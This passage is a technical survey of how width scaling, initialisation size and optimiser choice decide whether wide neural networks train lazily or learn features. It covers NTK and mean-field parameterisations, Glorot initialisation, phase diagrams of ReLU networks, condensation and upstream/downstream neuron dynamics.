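Even a network deep in the feature-learning regime trains almost linearly until about t₁. By then the neurons' contributions have lined up and their sum has grown by a factor of √m, but the network's output, which is this sum multiplied by the small α, is still too small to fit the data. The weights must grow further, and as they do, the gradients get larger and the weights grow faster. The loss therefore stays nearly flat for a while and then drops sharply.

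The crossover also means that widening a network at a fixed α makes it lazier, because √m·α grows. To study width without this side effect, Geiger and colleagues kept √m·α fixed. Wider networks then predicted better in both regimes because their outputs depended less on the random initialization, with fluctuations between runs that fell like 1/√m. Averaging the outputs of 20 separately trained networks removed nearly all the benefit of width.

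### Which regime predicted better

Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks did better on real images in the lazy regime than with feature learning. This held for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, but when each MNIST image was reduced to its ten main components, feature learning did as well or slightly better. A convolutional network did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10, but on Fashion-MNIST it did best in a narrow range of intermediate α.

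These experiments used only 10,000 training images, and the amount of data affects the comparison. In a 2020 follow-up, summarised by Geiger and colleagues, a convolutional network on MNIST did better with feature learning than with lazy training at every training-set size. Its error scaled as the number of examples to the power −1/2 with feature learning and −1/3 with lazy training. Four times as much data would therefore halve the error with feature learning but reduce it by only 37% with lazy training. The difference between architectures was more consistent across studies. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) reports that a broader comparison by Lee and co-authors in 2020 found that tangent-kernel methods often beat finite-width networks, but that conventional convolutional networks usually beat the kernels.

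### Exponents between 1/2 and 1

The two standard scalings divide the output by m^p with p = 1/2 or p = 1. Yu and Spiliopoulos (2022), in *Normalization effects on shallow neural networks and related asymptotic expansions*, studied the exponents in between. They let the number of training steps grow in proportion to m and set the learning rate proportional to m^−(2−2p), so that the output changes by an amount of order 1 over training. For smooth, bounded activation functions, they proved that every exponent strictly between 1/2 and 1 leads to the same limit, in which the tangent kernel keeps its starting value. This agrees with the bound on κ, since m·α(m) = m^(1−p) tends to infinity for every p below 1. The limit differs from the one for p = 1/2 only in that the random starting function disappears.

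In their experiments, however, test accuracy rose steadily with the exponent. They trained two-layer networks of 100 to 3,000 neurons on MNIST and an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with exponents from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Accuracy was highest at 1 in every case, and on MNIST the differences between exponents grew with the width.

The experiments are compatible with the limit theorem because networks can approach the limit extremely slowly. For exponents above 3/4, the leading correction to the limit shrinks like m^−(1−p). At p = 0.9, this factor is still 0.45 with 3,000 neurons, and reducing it to 0.04 would take about 10¹⁴ neurons. A network with p = 0.9 can therefore learn features at any practical width, even though it becomes lazy in the infinite-width limit.

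The higher accuracy may come partly from faster learning as well as better features, because accuracy on the training images also rose with the exponent and all the networks made the same number of passes through the data. Geiger and colleagues ruled out this effect in their own experiments by training every network until it fitted its data, and they found that fully connected networks did better when lazy, even on MNIST. Their task was also smaller, with two classes instead of ten and a sixth of the images.

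Yu and Spiliopoulos (2022), in *Normalization effects on deep neural networks*, gave each hidden layer its own exponent. In networks with two and three hidden layers, accuracy on MNIST depended mostly on the exponent of the last hidden layer, which scales the output, though 1 was the best exponent for every layer. Each layer needed its own learning rate, because with a shared one the output of a very wide network either vanishes or grows without limit. The theory assumes that only the last hidden layer widens. If the first hidden layer also widened and had an exponent above 1/2, the second hidden layer's pre-activations would vanish at initialization.

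### Unequal factors for the neurons

All these results give every neuron in a layer the same multiplier. Caron, Ayed and colleagues (2025), in *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling*, dropped this condition. They multiplied the contribution of neuron j by √λⱼ, with

λⱼ = c/m + (1 − c)μⱼ.

Here c is a number between 0 and 1, and the μⱼ are a fixed, decreasing sequence that sums to 1, such as 6/(π²j²). At finite width, the first m terms are rescaled to sum to 1. With c = 1, every multiplier is 1/√m. For any c, the squares of the multipliers sum to 1, so the output starts at about the same size as in the NTK parameterisation. With c = 1/2, the first neuron's multiplier is about 0.55 at any width, while that of a neuron far down the list is close to √(1/(2m)).

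Caron and colleagues trained only the first layer and fixed each output weight at 1 or −1, chosen at random. If c is above 0 and the network is wide enough, the training error falls to zero exponentially fast with high probability. If c is below 1, the hidden features change by an amount that does not shrink to zero as the width grows, even at a constant learning rate. The proof splits the tangent kernel into a part from the equal shares c/m and a part from the unequal shares. The first part stays nearly constant and guarantees that the error keeps falling, while the second can change during training.

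Under the lazy-training criterion, a 1/√m scaling implies laziness only if it applies to all neurons alike. In the two-layer bound, the curvature D²h shrinks with width because the largest multiplier is 1/√m. With unequal factors, the largest multiplier stays fixed as the width grows, so the curvature does too, and κ no longer goes to zero.

The exception is narrow. If μⱼ is 1/K for the first K neurons and zero for the rest, the network is the sum of an ordinary network with K neurons and a lazy one whose width keeps growing, and only the K neurons learn features. Neal's heavy-tailed output weights had a similar effect in 1994, since they kept a few neurons important at any width.

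In experiments with 2,000 neurons, the benefit of unequal factors depended on the task. When the target function was a single ReLU neuron in ten dimensions, all the networks fitted the 100 training examples, but those with unequal factors did much better on new inputs. On MNIST and CIFAR, equal factors gave the best test accuracy. But unequal factors helped when Caron and colleagues removed most of the neurons after training, because they made the important neurons easy to identify. In the CIFAR tests, the inputs were features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on other images, which may have left little for the new network to learn.

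### Features in the lazy limit

St-Arnaud and colleagues challenged the idea that a lazy network learns no features. They argued that the tiny changes in its activations add up, as Jacot and colleagues had noted, and proved that the inner product of the last hidden layer's activations at two inputs keeps changing during training. They also trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on text and measured the last hidden layer's total change, the square root of the sum of squared changes. It was 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at 30,000.

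The argument depends on how one measures the change. If m activations each change by about 1/√m, the total change is of order 1. The inner product also changes by an amount of order 1, but it is a sum of m terms and grows like m. The feature kernel divides this sum by m, as does a new output layer with the usual 1/√m multiplier, so the change vanishes as the network widens. St-Arnaud and colleagues avoid this by keeping the last hidden layer finite and widening only the others. The output multiplier then does not shrink, and the last hidden layer can learn features as it would in any finite network.

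Their measurements do not follow the lazy pattern either. Tripling the width of a lazy network should leave the total change about the same and reduce the change in each activation by a factor of about √3. In the experiment, the total change more than doubled, and the largest change in a single activation rose from 0.096 to 0.138. Either the networks were not close to the lazy limit, or something besides the width differed between the runs.

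## 2020: what a factor of 1/√m on the first layer does

The earlier results on lazy training concern networks whose output is scaled. In 2020, Yang and Hu gave each layer its own exponents for the multiplier and the starting weights. We can work out the effect of a width factor in the first layer from their smallest example, a two-layer network with a single input. The effect depends on the activation function and on whether the starting weights change along with the factor.

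### A network with two exponents

Write the network as

f(x) = m^(−q) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(m^(−p) wⱼ·x).

The factor m^(−p) scales the first layer and m^(−q) scales the output. With p = 1/2 the pre-activations are √m times smaller than with p = 0, and with p = −1/2 they are √m times larger. The NTK parameterisation has p = 0 and q = 1/2, and the mean-field parameterisation has p = 0 and q = 1. The inputs have length about 1 and their dimension d stays fixed.

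Let hⱼ = m^(−p) wⱼ·x be the pre-activation of neuron j, and let Aⱼ = m^(−q) aⱼ be its output weight together with the multiplier. For one gradient step on an example x′ whose output falls short by e, Yang and Hu's formula, extended from one input to d inputs, reads

Δhⱼ(x) = η e · m^(−2p) · Aⱼ · σ′(hⱼ(x′)) · (x·x′).

The factor m^(−p) scales both the gradient with respect to wⱼ and the effect of the new wⱼ on the pre-activation. A factor of 1/√m on the first layer therefore slows the movement of the pre-activations by a factor of m.

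Yang and Hu use the formula to compare the NTK and mean-field scalings. The results below for a first layer scaled by 1/√m follow from the formula but are not theorems in their paper.

### ReLU: the factor moves outside

ReLU is positively homogeneous, so σ(m^(−p)z) = m^(−p)σ(z) and

f(x) = m^(−(p+q)) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x).

For given weights, a ReLU network's output depends on p and q only through their sum. Two networks with the same p + q are therefore the same function of their trainable weights and have the same gradients. If they start from the same weights, they stay identical under any optimiser, for any number of steps.

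Dividing the first layer of a network in the NTK parameterisation by √m, while leaving the starting weights at variance 1, gives p = q = 1/2. The sum is then 1, and the result is exactly the mean-field network. At a fixed learning rate, it barely trains. With m = 10,000, η = 0.1 and e = 1, the first step moves the output by about 0.00001, compared with 0.1 before the division. The network learns features when the learning rate is proportional to m, but an experimenter who added the factor and kept the old learning rate could easily miss this.

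With p = 1/2 and q = 0, the network has a factor of 1/√m on the first layer and none on the output. Since p + q = 1/2, this is the lazy NTK network. A network with its first layer divided by √m can therefore be lazy or learn features, depending on the factor on its output.

Luo, Xu and colleagues tested a closely related identity in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*. They trained networks of 1,000 to 40,000 neurons on four data points, drawing the weights of both layers with standard deviation 1, 1/√m or 1/m, and compared networks whose output multiplier compensated for the difference. They measured how the relative movement of the first layer changed with width, and the three choices of standard deviation gave very similar results.

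The identity holds only if the factor also applies to any biases, which is easy to overlook in code. If the neurons instead compute σ(wⱼ·x/√m + bⱼ) with random biases of order 1, almost every bias in a wide network is much larger than wⱼ·x/√m, so almost every neuron is either on for all ordinary inputs or off for all of them. Such neurons do not cross the kink in ReLU on these inputs, so the network's output approaches a linear function of x plus a constant.

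### Tanh: the network becomes linear

Tanh has no such identity. With unit-variance weights and p = 1/2, the pre-activation of a typical neuron is about 1/√m. At m = 10,000 that is 0.01, where tanh deviates from a straight line by 0.003%. Even at m = 64 the deviation is only about 0.5%. Replacing tanh(z) by z gives

f(x) ≈ m^(−(q+1/2)) Σⱼ aⱼ wⱼ·x,

which is linear in x. No matter how many neurons it has, such a network can't represent a curved boundary between two classes.

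No fixed number of training steps is enough to correct this as m grows. A neuron leaves the nearly linear part of tanh only when its pre-activation reaches order 1, which requires its weight vector to grow to a length of about √m. But at learning rates that keep the output stable, each step moves the weights by at most order 1.

With q = 0 and a fixed learning rate, the weights move by only about 1/√m per step, so training is lazy. The tangent kernel tends to 2x·x′, with half coming from each layer, and gradient descent on the network amounts to ordinary linear regression. With q = 1/2 and a learning rate proportional to m, the weights move by order 1, but the neurons remain linear. Yang and Hu show that, in this kind of limit, an infinitely wide linear network with d inputs and one output is equivalent to one with only d + 1 hidden neurons and suitable starting weights. A very wide tanh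 network with ten inputs and a factor of 1/√m on each layer would therefore train like a linear network with eleven hidden neurons.

The restriction on the number of steps matters. Once the network has found the best linear fit, the only remaining gradient comes from the curvature of tanh, which at this scale is weaker by a factor of about m. If the data contain something nonlinear that the neurons can fit, a rough estimate is that they need on the order of m steps to move beyond the linear fit. Real training runs can be that long. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) criticises the usual assumption of a fixed number of steps, pointing out that the number of steps grows like the square of the width when the amount of training data grows with the number of weights.

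Smoothed versions of ReLU, like tanh, are nearly linear at small pre-activations. For example, GELU, which is common in language models, returns 0.00504 at a pre-activation of 0.01, less than 1% away from the straight line z/2. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) notes that multiplying the weights on one side of a ReLU layer by a positive constant and dividing those on the other side by the same constant leaves the function exactly unchanged, but doing this in a network with GELU changes the function.

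### The exchange rule

The loss of nonlinearity comes from the small pre-activations, and larger starting weights can restore their size. To see what this does to training, one needs the rule for trading a multiplier against starting weights and learning rate. Yang and Hu state it in exponents. In words, for plain gradient descent:

*Multiply a layer's multiplier by k, divide its starting weights by k, and divide its learning rate by k². The network then computes the same function at every step of training.*

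The square arises for the same reason as the exponent 2p above. Changing the multiplier and the starting weights but not the learning rate therefore makes that layer's effective learning rate k² times larger.

The rule explains how the mean-field network can appear in two forms that look like opposites. Applying the rule with k = √m to both layers of its usual form produces

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(√m wⱼ·x),

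with all starting weights of variance 1/m and a constant learning rate. This is µP for a two-layer network, and it *multiplies* the first layer by √m. The ReLU network with p = q = 1/2 *divides* the first layer by √m, yet with unit-variance weights and a learning rate proportional to m it trains identically. The sign of the exponent on the first layer, taken alone, does not determine the regime.

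Pehlevan and Bordelon describe the feature-learning networks as a one-parameter family whose members differ only by such exchanges. Their exponent b₁ refers to the variance of the first layer's starting weights, while Yang and Hu's refers to the standard deviation, so µP has b₁ = 1 in Pehlevan and Bordelon's notation and b₁ = 1/2 in Yang and Hu's.

### Dividing the first layer and enlarging its weights

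If p = 1/2 and the first-layer weights start with variance m instead of 1, the larger weights cancel the factor exactly. The network then computes the same function at the start as it would with neither change, and tanh neurons again operate in their curved range.

If the learning rate stays the same, however, the first layer now trains m times more slowly. With the compensated division, each pre-activation moves by about 1/m^(3/2) in one step, compared with about 1/√m in the NTK parameterisation, so training is even lazier. The first layer's part of the tangent kernel shrinks by a factor of m, which leaves only the feature kernel. The output layer trains as before, so the network still learns, but only by reweighting random features.

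Kim derives the same squared factor for pairs of weight matrices in Transformers. Multiplying one matrix by c and dividing its partner by c leaves the network's function unchanged. In the next step of gradient descent, the larger matrix changes c² times less relative to its size, and the smaller one c² times more. For the 1/√m factor on the first layer, c is √m, and a fixed multiplier replaces the smaller matrix.

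An experiment by Kim shows that the effect can be large. Kim took a partly trained language model with 123.8 million weights, rescaled its matrix pairs in this way and resumed training. The loss barely changed at the restart, but by the end the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 3.78 higher than an unmodified copy's. Periodically restoring the balance between the matrices brought the perplexity to within 0.02 of the copy's.

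### Multiplying by √m

The opposite change sets p = −1/2 and gives the starting weights variance 1/m. This again leaves the initial function unchanged, but the first layer trains m times faster. That is far too fast for a network in the NTK parameterisation, because one step changes each pre-activation by about √m.

The table compares five networks at m = 10,000. They all multiply the output by 1/√m, use the same constant learning rate and start with pre-activations of order 1. The entries are first-order estimates that leave out constants.

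| Network | First-layer multiplier | Starting size of first-layer weights | Output weight, with its multiplier | Change in a pre-activation | Change in the output due to the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK parameterisation | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| First layer divided by √m, weights enlarged | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| First layer multiplied by √m, weights shrunk | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
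| Output weights shrunk by √m | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| µP: first layer multiplied, all weights shrunk | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

If the output weights, including their multiplier, have size m^(−s) and the learning rate is proportional to m^(−c), the pre-activations change by about m^(−(2p+s+c)). Kalra and Barkeshli give the condition 2p + s + c = 0 for a first layer that learns features under plain gradient descent. Of the five networks, only µP satisfies it.

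Neither multiplying the first layer by √m nor shrinking the output weights is enough by itself. Yang and Hu note that in networks with more hidden layers, a smaller output lets the later hidden layers learn features. But the first layer's pre-activations would still change by only about 1/m, so they added the factor of √m.

A lower learning rate cannot replace the smaller output weights. Let v be the typical size of an output weight with its multiplier, and r the effective learning rate of the first layer. One step changes each pre-activation by about r·v. Each neuron moves in proportion to its own output weight, so on the training example the resulting changes in the output all have the same sign and add up to about m·r·v². For the features to move by order 1, r·v must be about 1, so the output moves by about m·v. This stays bounded only if v is at most of order 1/m. The initial output is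 a sum of m random terms of that size, so it must be at most about 1/√m.

In the third row of the table, v is 0.01. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 would bring the change in the pre-activations down to 1, but the output would still change by about 100. Cutting it by a factor of 10,000 would bring the change in the output down to about 1, but the pre-activations would then change by only 0.01, as in the NTK network.

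Researchers disagree about how far this argument applies to larger networks. It assumes that the changes in the activations align with the initial output weights. In a two-layer network this happens from the first gradient step, as the formula for Δhⱼ shows. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) treats the degree of alignment as a quantity to measure in each network. Under its weaker assumptions, even the standard and NTK parameterisations can learn features if every layer has a suitable learning rate. Kalra and Barkeshli report that alignment grows during training but typically stays far below its maximum.

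### Other optimisers

The factors of m in the table apply to plain gradient descent, in which the size of an update is proportional to the gradient. Most large models are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so the size of the update doesn't depend on the scale of the gradient. Adafactor does something similar and then multiplies the update by the size of the weights. The exchange rule is therefore different for these optimizers.

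| Optimiser | Size of an update | Learning rate when the multiplier grows by k and the starting weights shrink by k |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Learning rate × gradient | Divide by k² |
| Adam | Learning rate | Divide by k |
| Adafactor | Learning rate × size of the weights | Leave unchanged |

Dividing the first layer by √m and enlarging its starting weights to match therefore slows that layer by a factor of m under gradient descent, by √m under Adam and not at all under Adafactor. Under Adam, unlike under gradient descent, the size of the output weights doesn't affect the speed of the first layer, so changing the optimiser can change a network's regime. According to *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), a network in the standard parameterisation, trained at its largest stable learning rate, is lazy under gradient descent but learns features under Adam.

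A model with two weights shows how much a missing adjustment can change a training step. Kim considers f = ab with a target of 0, starting either from a = b = 1 or from a = c and b = 1/c. Both versions output 1. With c = 100 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first Adam step lowers every weight by 0.01. The first version then outputs 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. In the second, b falls from 0.01 to 0, so the output falls from 1 to 0.

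In practice the rule holds only approximately. Adam adds a small constant ε to the denominator of its update to avoid dividing by zero, and a parameterisation can make gradients smaller than ε. When Everett and colleagues corrected for this, parameterisations that are equivalent in theory performed very similarly. Kalra and Barkeshli add that gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, can also break the equivalence.

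### A real case: Glorot initialization

The Glorot rule, TensorFlow's default for starting weights, shrinks a very wide first layer in this way. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, proposed it as a compromise between the forward rule, variance 1/fan-in, and the backward rule, 1/fan-out, which agree only if neighbouring layers have the same width:

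variance = 2/(fan-in + fan-out).

The first layer has fan-in d and fan-out m. For inputs with entries of size 1, the pre-activations have variance 2d/(d + m). This was harmless in Glorot and Bengio's experiments. Their hidden layers had 1,000 neurons and one of their main datasets had 32 × 32 images (1,024 inputs), so the variance was 1.01. The problem appears when the hidden layer is much wider than the input. The next table uses the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, again with entries of size 1.

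| Width m | Typical starting pre-activation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 |

When m is much larger than d, the pre-activations shrink like √(2d/m), so Glorot and Bengio's rule makes the tanh neurons in a very wide first layer nearly linear. They warned against such "overly linear units", which "will not compute something interesting".

Two papers from 2020 seem to disagree about this rule. Luo and colleagues mapped how the starting sizes of the two layers affect training, and they put the rule at the same point as the mean-field network, which learns features. Yang and Hu call the rule's infinite-width limit pathological.

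For ReLU, Luo and colleagues are right. Under Glorot's rule the output weights have variance 2/(m + 1), so in a very wide network both layers start with weights of size about √(2/m). Moving these two factors outside the activation function gives

f(x) ≈ (2/m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)

with unit-variance weights, which is the mean-field form. Luo and colleagues compare networks only up to a change in the speed of training, so their classification does not say which learning rate is needed. The exchange rule supplies it: a constant learning rate η in the original network corresponds to ηm/2 in the mean-field form. A wide two-layer ReLU network with Glorot's starting weights therefore learns features at an ordinary, fixed learning rate.

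Yang and Hu require pre-activations of order 1 at the start, and they prove their classification for tanh and a smoothed ReLU. With these functions, the network does become linear as the first layer shrinks. Yang and Hu also define feature learning by the absolute change in the activations, whereas Luo and colleagues measure how far the first-layer weights move relative to their starting size. In the ReLU network the activations start at about 1/√m and change by about 1/√m, so the change vanishes in absolute terms but is large relative to where they started. The relative measure is more informative for ReLU, because moving a constant from one layer to the other changes the absolute size of the activations without changing the function. The absolute size matters for tanh, because tanh is close to linear only near zero. With 100,000 neurons on MNIST, a typical neuron starts at 0.12, where tanh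 is within about half a percent of a straight line.

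## 2020 to 2025: how the starting sizes of the two layers decide the regime

*Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, by Luo, Xu, Ma and Zhang, places every combination of starting sizes and output divisor on one map. Its coordinates are the overall scale of the network and the ratio between the two layers' starting weights. In 2024 another group studied this ratio at finite width and found that a ReLU network learns features quickly when it starts with small first-layer weights and large output weights. This doesn't contradict the finding that dividing the first layer by √m slows that layer's learning, because shrinking the starting weights and adding a divisor are different operations.

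### Two coordinates

Take the network f(x) = (1/s) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x) with a fixed divisor s. The output weights start with standard deviation β₁ and the first-layer weights with standard deviation β₂. Dividing each weight by its starting size gives ãⱼ = aⱼ/β₁ and w̃ⱼ = wⱼ/β₂, which start at order 1 in every such network. With ReLU, β₂ moves outside the activation function, so

f(x) = P Σⱼ ãⱼσ(w̃ⱼ·x), where P = β₁β₂/s.

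Under gradient flow on half the squared error, the rescaled weights follow

dãⱼ/dT = (1/R) E[e σ(w̃ⱼ·x)] and dw̃ⱼ/dT = R E[e ãⱼσ′(w̃ⱼ·x) x], where R = β₁/β₂.

Here e is again the shortfall of the output, E averages over the training data, and T is the training time divided by s. The three original settings appear only through P and R, so two networks with the same P and R train alike except for their speed. Luo and colleagues describe how a scheme changes as the width m grows with two exponents, γ and γ′, defined by P ~ m^(−γ) and R ~ m^(−γ′). A larger γ means a smaller overall scale. A positive γ′ means that the output weights start smaller than the first-layer weights.

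The familiar schemes occupy only three points on the map, if the input dimension stays fixed:

| Scheme | First-layer size β₂ | Output size β₁ | Divisor s | γ | γ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/√d | 1/√m | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| He | √(2/d) | √(2/m) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| NTK | 1 | 1 | √m | 1/2 | 0 |
| Glorot | √(2/(d + m)) | √(2/(m + 1)) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean-field | 1 | 1 | m | 1 | 0 |

### Three regimes

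Luo and colleagues classify the points by how far the first-layer weights move relative to their starting size. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, restate the two theorems informally. Both hold with high probability over the starting weights and cover the whole of training:

- If γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1, the relative movement tends to zero as the width grows. This is the linear regime.
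- If γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1, it tends to infinity. This is the condensed regime.

The critical regime lies on the boundary between the linear and condensed regimes, where the movement is of order 1. The mean-field and Glorot schemes are in the critical regime, and the other three are in the linear regime.

A rough estimate explains the shape of the boundary. Once the m contributions line up, each must change by about 1/(Pm), or m^(γ−1), times its starting size to produce an output of order 1. If γ is below 1, this is a small fraction of the starting size, so training is lazy. If γ is above 1, the contributions must grow many times over, and the ratio R determines which layer grows. When R is small, the output weights change much faster than the first layer. Dividing the second equation of motion by the first shows that by the time the output weights have grown to a size A, the first layer has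 moved by about (RA)². With A = m^(γ−1), this movement stays small as long as γ′ > γ − 1. A network with a tiny output can therefore still be lazy in its first layer if its output weights start small enough compared with the first-layer weights. In that case, the output weights move a lot, and the network fits the data by reweighting nearly fixed features.

Luo and colleagues illustrated the regimes by training networks of 1,000 neurons on four data points with one-dimensional inputs. In the linear regime, the neurons' directions hardly changed. In the condensed regime, the neurons that contributed to the output aligned with a few directions. With one input and a bias, a neuron's direction determines where its ReLU bends, so the condensed network's output has only a few bends despite its 1,000 neurons.

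### Condensation

Xu and colleagues call this gathering "condensation" and define it as a tendency of neurons in the same layer to form groups with similar outputs. Two ReLU neurons that point in the same direction can be merged into one by adding their contributions, so a condensed wide network computes the same function as a much narrower one.

The usual explanation is that when the weights start small, the output is close to zero, so the error is the same whatever the neurons do, and each neuron moves independently under the same equation. If that equation has fewer stable directions than the network has neurons, many neurons must end up sharing one. For activation functions that are smooth at zero, experiments suggest that neurons settle on at most 2p directions at this stage, where p is the order of the lowest derivative that is nonzero at zero. Tanh has p = 1, and its neurons settle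 on one pair of opposite directions. The function x·tanh(x) has p = 2 and produces two pairs. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) maps this early stage, and Xu and colleagues credit it with estimating how long the process takes when p = 1.

The number of groups then usually grows. Xu and colleagues trained 100 ReLU neurons, with starting weights of standard deviation 1/m², to fit a function with four bends. The neurons first gathered on a few directions and then spread to more as the fit improved, so the network's function became more complicated in steps.

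*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves that condensation can occur even when the network could fit the data without it. The paper studies a ReLU network that learns a linear function from Gaussian inputs. Two neurons pointing in opposite directions along the target are enough to fit the function exactly. With four or more neurons, infinitely many other arrangements also fit exactly, and gradient descent would stay at any of them if it started there. But training both layers on one example at a time, from small enough weights, brings every neuron close to one of the two target directions. This happens because, for Gaussian inputs, a linear target pulls on each neuron's weights equally strongly whichever way the neuron points. The component along the target therefore grows exponentially while the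 rest stays about as small as it was. The theorem holds at finite width, but it requires the starting sizes of the two layers to be within a factor of 5/4 of each other, and least squares could have solved the task directly.

Condensation is less complete in larger networks. Xu and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 32 filters on MNIST from very small weights. Its filters converged on two opposite directions, and it reached 97.62% test accuracy. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found clear condensation in the last convolutional layer but much less in the first. In *Empirical Phase Diagram for Three-layer Neural Networks with Infinite Width*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) extended the phase diagram by experiment to networks with one more layer and found that each layer has a similar diagram of its own.

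The overview also links condensation to reasoning in transformers, the type of network behind language models. In one experiment, a transformer was trained on 14 of the 16 compositions of four simple arithmetic functions and tested on the other two. With large starting weights, it only memorised the training data. With smaller starting weights, it generalised first to new numbers and then, as they were made smaller still, to the two unseen compositions. Its neurons also condensed more strongly at smaller starting weights. This is a correlation in a small synthetic task, so it doesn't establish that condensation causes the better generalisation.

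Xu and colleagues propose that software libraries let users set the exponent γ in the starting size m^(−γ) directly, much like a learning rate. This γ applies to a single weight matrix, so if both layers of a two-layer network use it, the overall exponent on the map is 2γ. The common value γ = 1/2 then gives the critical point, and their example of an alternative, γ = 3/4, lies in the condensed regime. But small starting weights can slow training considerably. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also encourages condensation, and in the experiments Xu and colleagues describe, it reached a good fit sooner than small starting weights did.

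### A difference that training conserves

The map shows what happens at the end of training in the limit of infinite width. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, instead followed individual neurons at finite width, using a quantity that gradient flow leaves unchanged. Let the two layers have learning rates ηₐ and η_w, and let g be the sum over the training examples of eσ′(w·x)x. For a ReLU neuron without a bias, the weights follow

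da/dt = ηₐ w·g and dw/dt = η_w a g.

Then a² grows at the rate 2ηₐ a(w·g) and ‖w‖² at the rate 2η_w a(w·g), so the difference

δ = η_w a² − ηₐ‖w‖²

keeps its starting value for every neuron, whatever the data. Kunin and colleagues call a neuron upstream if δ is positive, downstream if it is negative and balanced if it is zero. Upstream neurons have relatively large output weights, or a relatively high learning rate in the first layer.

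What a neuron contributes to the output depends only on its direction w/‖w‖ and its strength μ = |a|‖w‖. The same force g drives both, but at different speeds. With both learning rates equal to 1 and |δ| much larger than μ in the unbalanced cases, the force is multiplied by the following factors:

| Neuron | Factor for the direction | Factor for the strength |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | δ/μ | δ |
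| Balanced | 1 | 2μ |
| Downstream | μ/\|δ\| | \|δ\| |

When μ is small, the network's output starts near zero. A balanced neuron then turns at an ordinary speed while its strength grows slowly, so it can reach a good direction before the network fits the data. An upstream neuron does the same much faster. A downstream neuron quickly changes its strength but hardly turns. If there are enough neurons to fit the data with their initial directions, the tangent kernel stays constant and training is lazy even though the overall scale is small. If there are too few, the network fits the data as well as those directions allow, and training then stalls until the neurons have slowly turned. Kunin and colleagues call this a delayed rich regime, with a delay that grows with |δ|.

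Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, proved that when one neuron learns from another on Gaussian inputs with a large imbalance D, the time needed to align is of order 1/D if the neuron is upstream and of order D if it is downstream, although both versions compute the same function at the start. The imbalance can also determine which neurons learn. Wang started eight neurons with the same direction and a strength of 1/8 each. When all had the same imbalance, they shared the target feature equally. When one was upstream and seven were downstream, with D = 32, the upstream neuron learned the whole feature and the contributions of the others fell to zero, but the final function was the same as in the equal case.

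The advantage of an upstream start depends on the nonlinearity. In a linear network with a single neuron, the output is aw·x and the tangent kernel depends on the weights only through a² and w. If a is large, a small change in w fits the data and the kernel barely changes, so an upstream linear network is lazy. In a ReLU network, a small change in a very short vector w can turn it far enough to switch the neuron on for different inputs, which changes the kernel. Kunin and colleagues therefore find rapid feature learning in linear networks only when the layers are balanced. In *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers*, Pang, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026) reached a partly similar conclusion for the first two steps of training a two-layer linear network. Unequal learning rates gave the lowest test error after one step, but equal rates became locally optimal after two if the network was wide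 enough.

### Tests of upstream starts

Kunin and colleagues repeated Chizat and colleagues' experiment in which 50 ReLU neurons learn from a teacher network of three. In the two-dimensional version, their upstream network started with output weights of size 1 and first-layer weights of length 0.01, and their downstream network started with these sizes swapped. Only the upstream neurons lined up with the teacher's directions. In the 100-dimensional version, Kunin and colleagues varied both the overall scale and δ, with 16 random starts per setting, and found the lowest test error at a small overall scale with a large positive δ.

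Four further experiments used deeper networks, for which the theory gives no exact solution. Each divided the starting weights of the first layer (or of the convolutional filters) by a factor c. In networks without normalisation layers, which rescale signals automatically, the experiments also multiplied the last layer by c to keep the starting function the same. A value of c above 1 makes the start more upstream.

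**Activation patterns.** They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST for 500 epochs and averaged eight runs. They measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values, how many hidden neurons had switched between on and off, and how much the tangent kernel had changed. Changes in the kernel followed the switching of neurons more closely than the distance the weights moved. An upstream start increased these changes, and a downstream start reduced them.

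**Early layers of convolutional networks.** A small ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10 with filters enlarged from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 pixels to make their patterns easy to see. Trained filters in such networks often resemble edge detectors. Networks with an upstream start, in which the filters began with smaller weights, learned much smoother filters. This made the first layer easier to interpret, but all the networks reached similar training and test accuracy.

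The Random Hierarchy Model generates artificial classification tasks in which each class can be represented by any of several pairs of symbols, each of those symbols by any of several pairs at the next level, and so on. Kunin and colleagues used eight classes, three levels, eight symbols per level and four equivalent pairs for each symbol. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, varying c from 0.03 to 10 and using six random configurations. Upstream networks needed fewer examples to reach a given accuracy, and downstream networks needed more.

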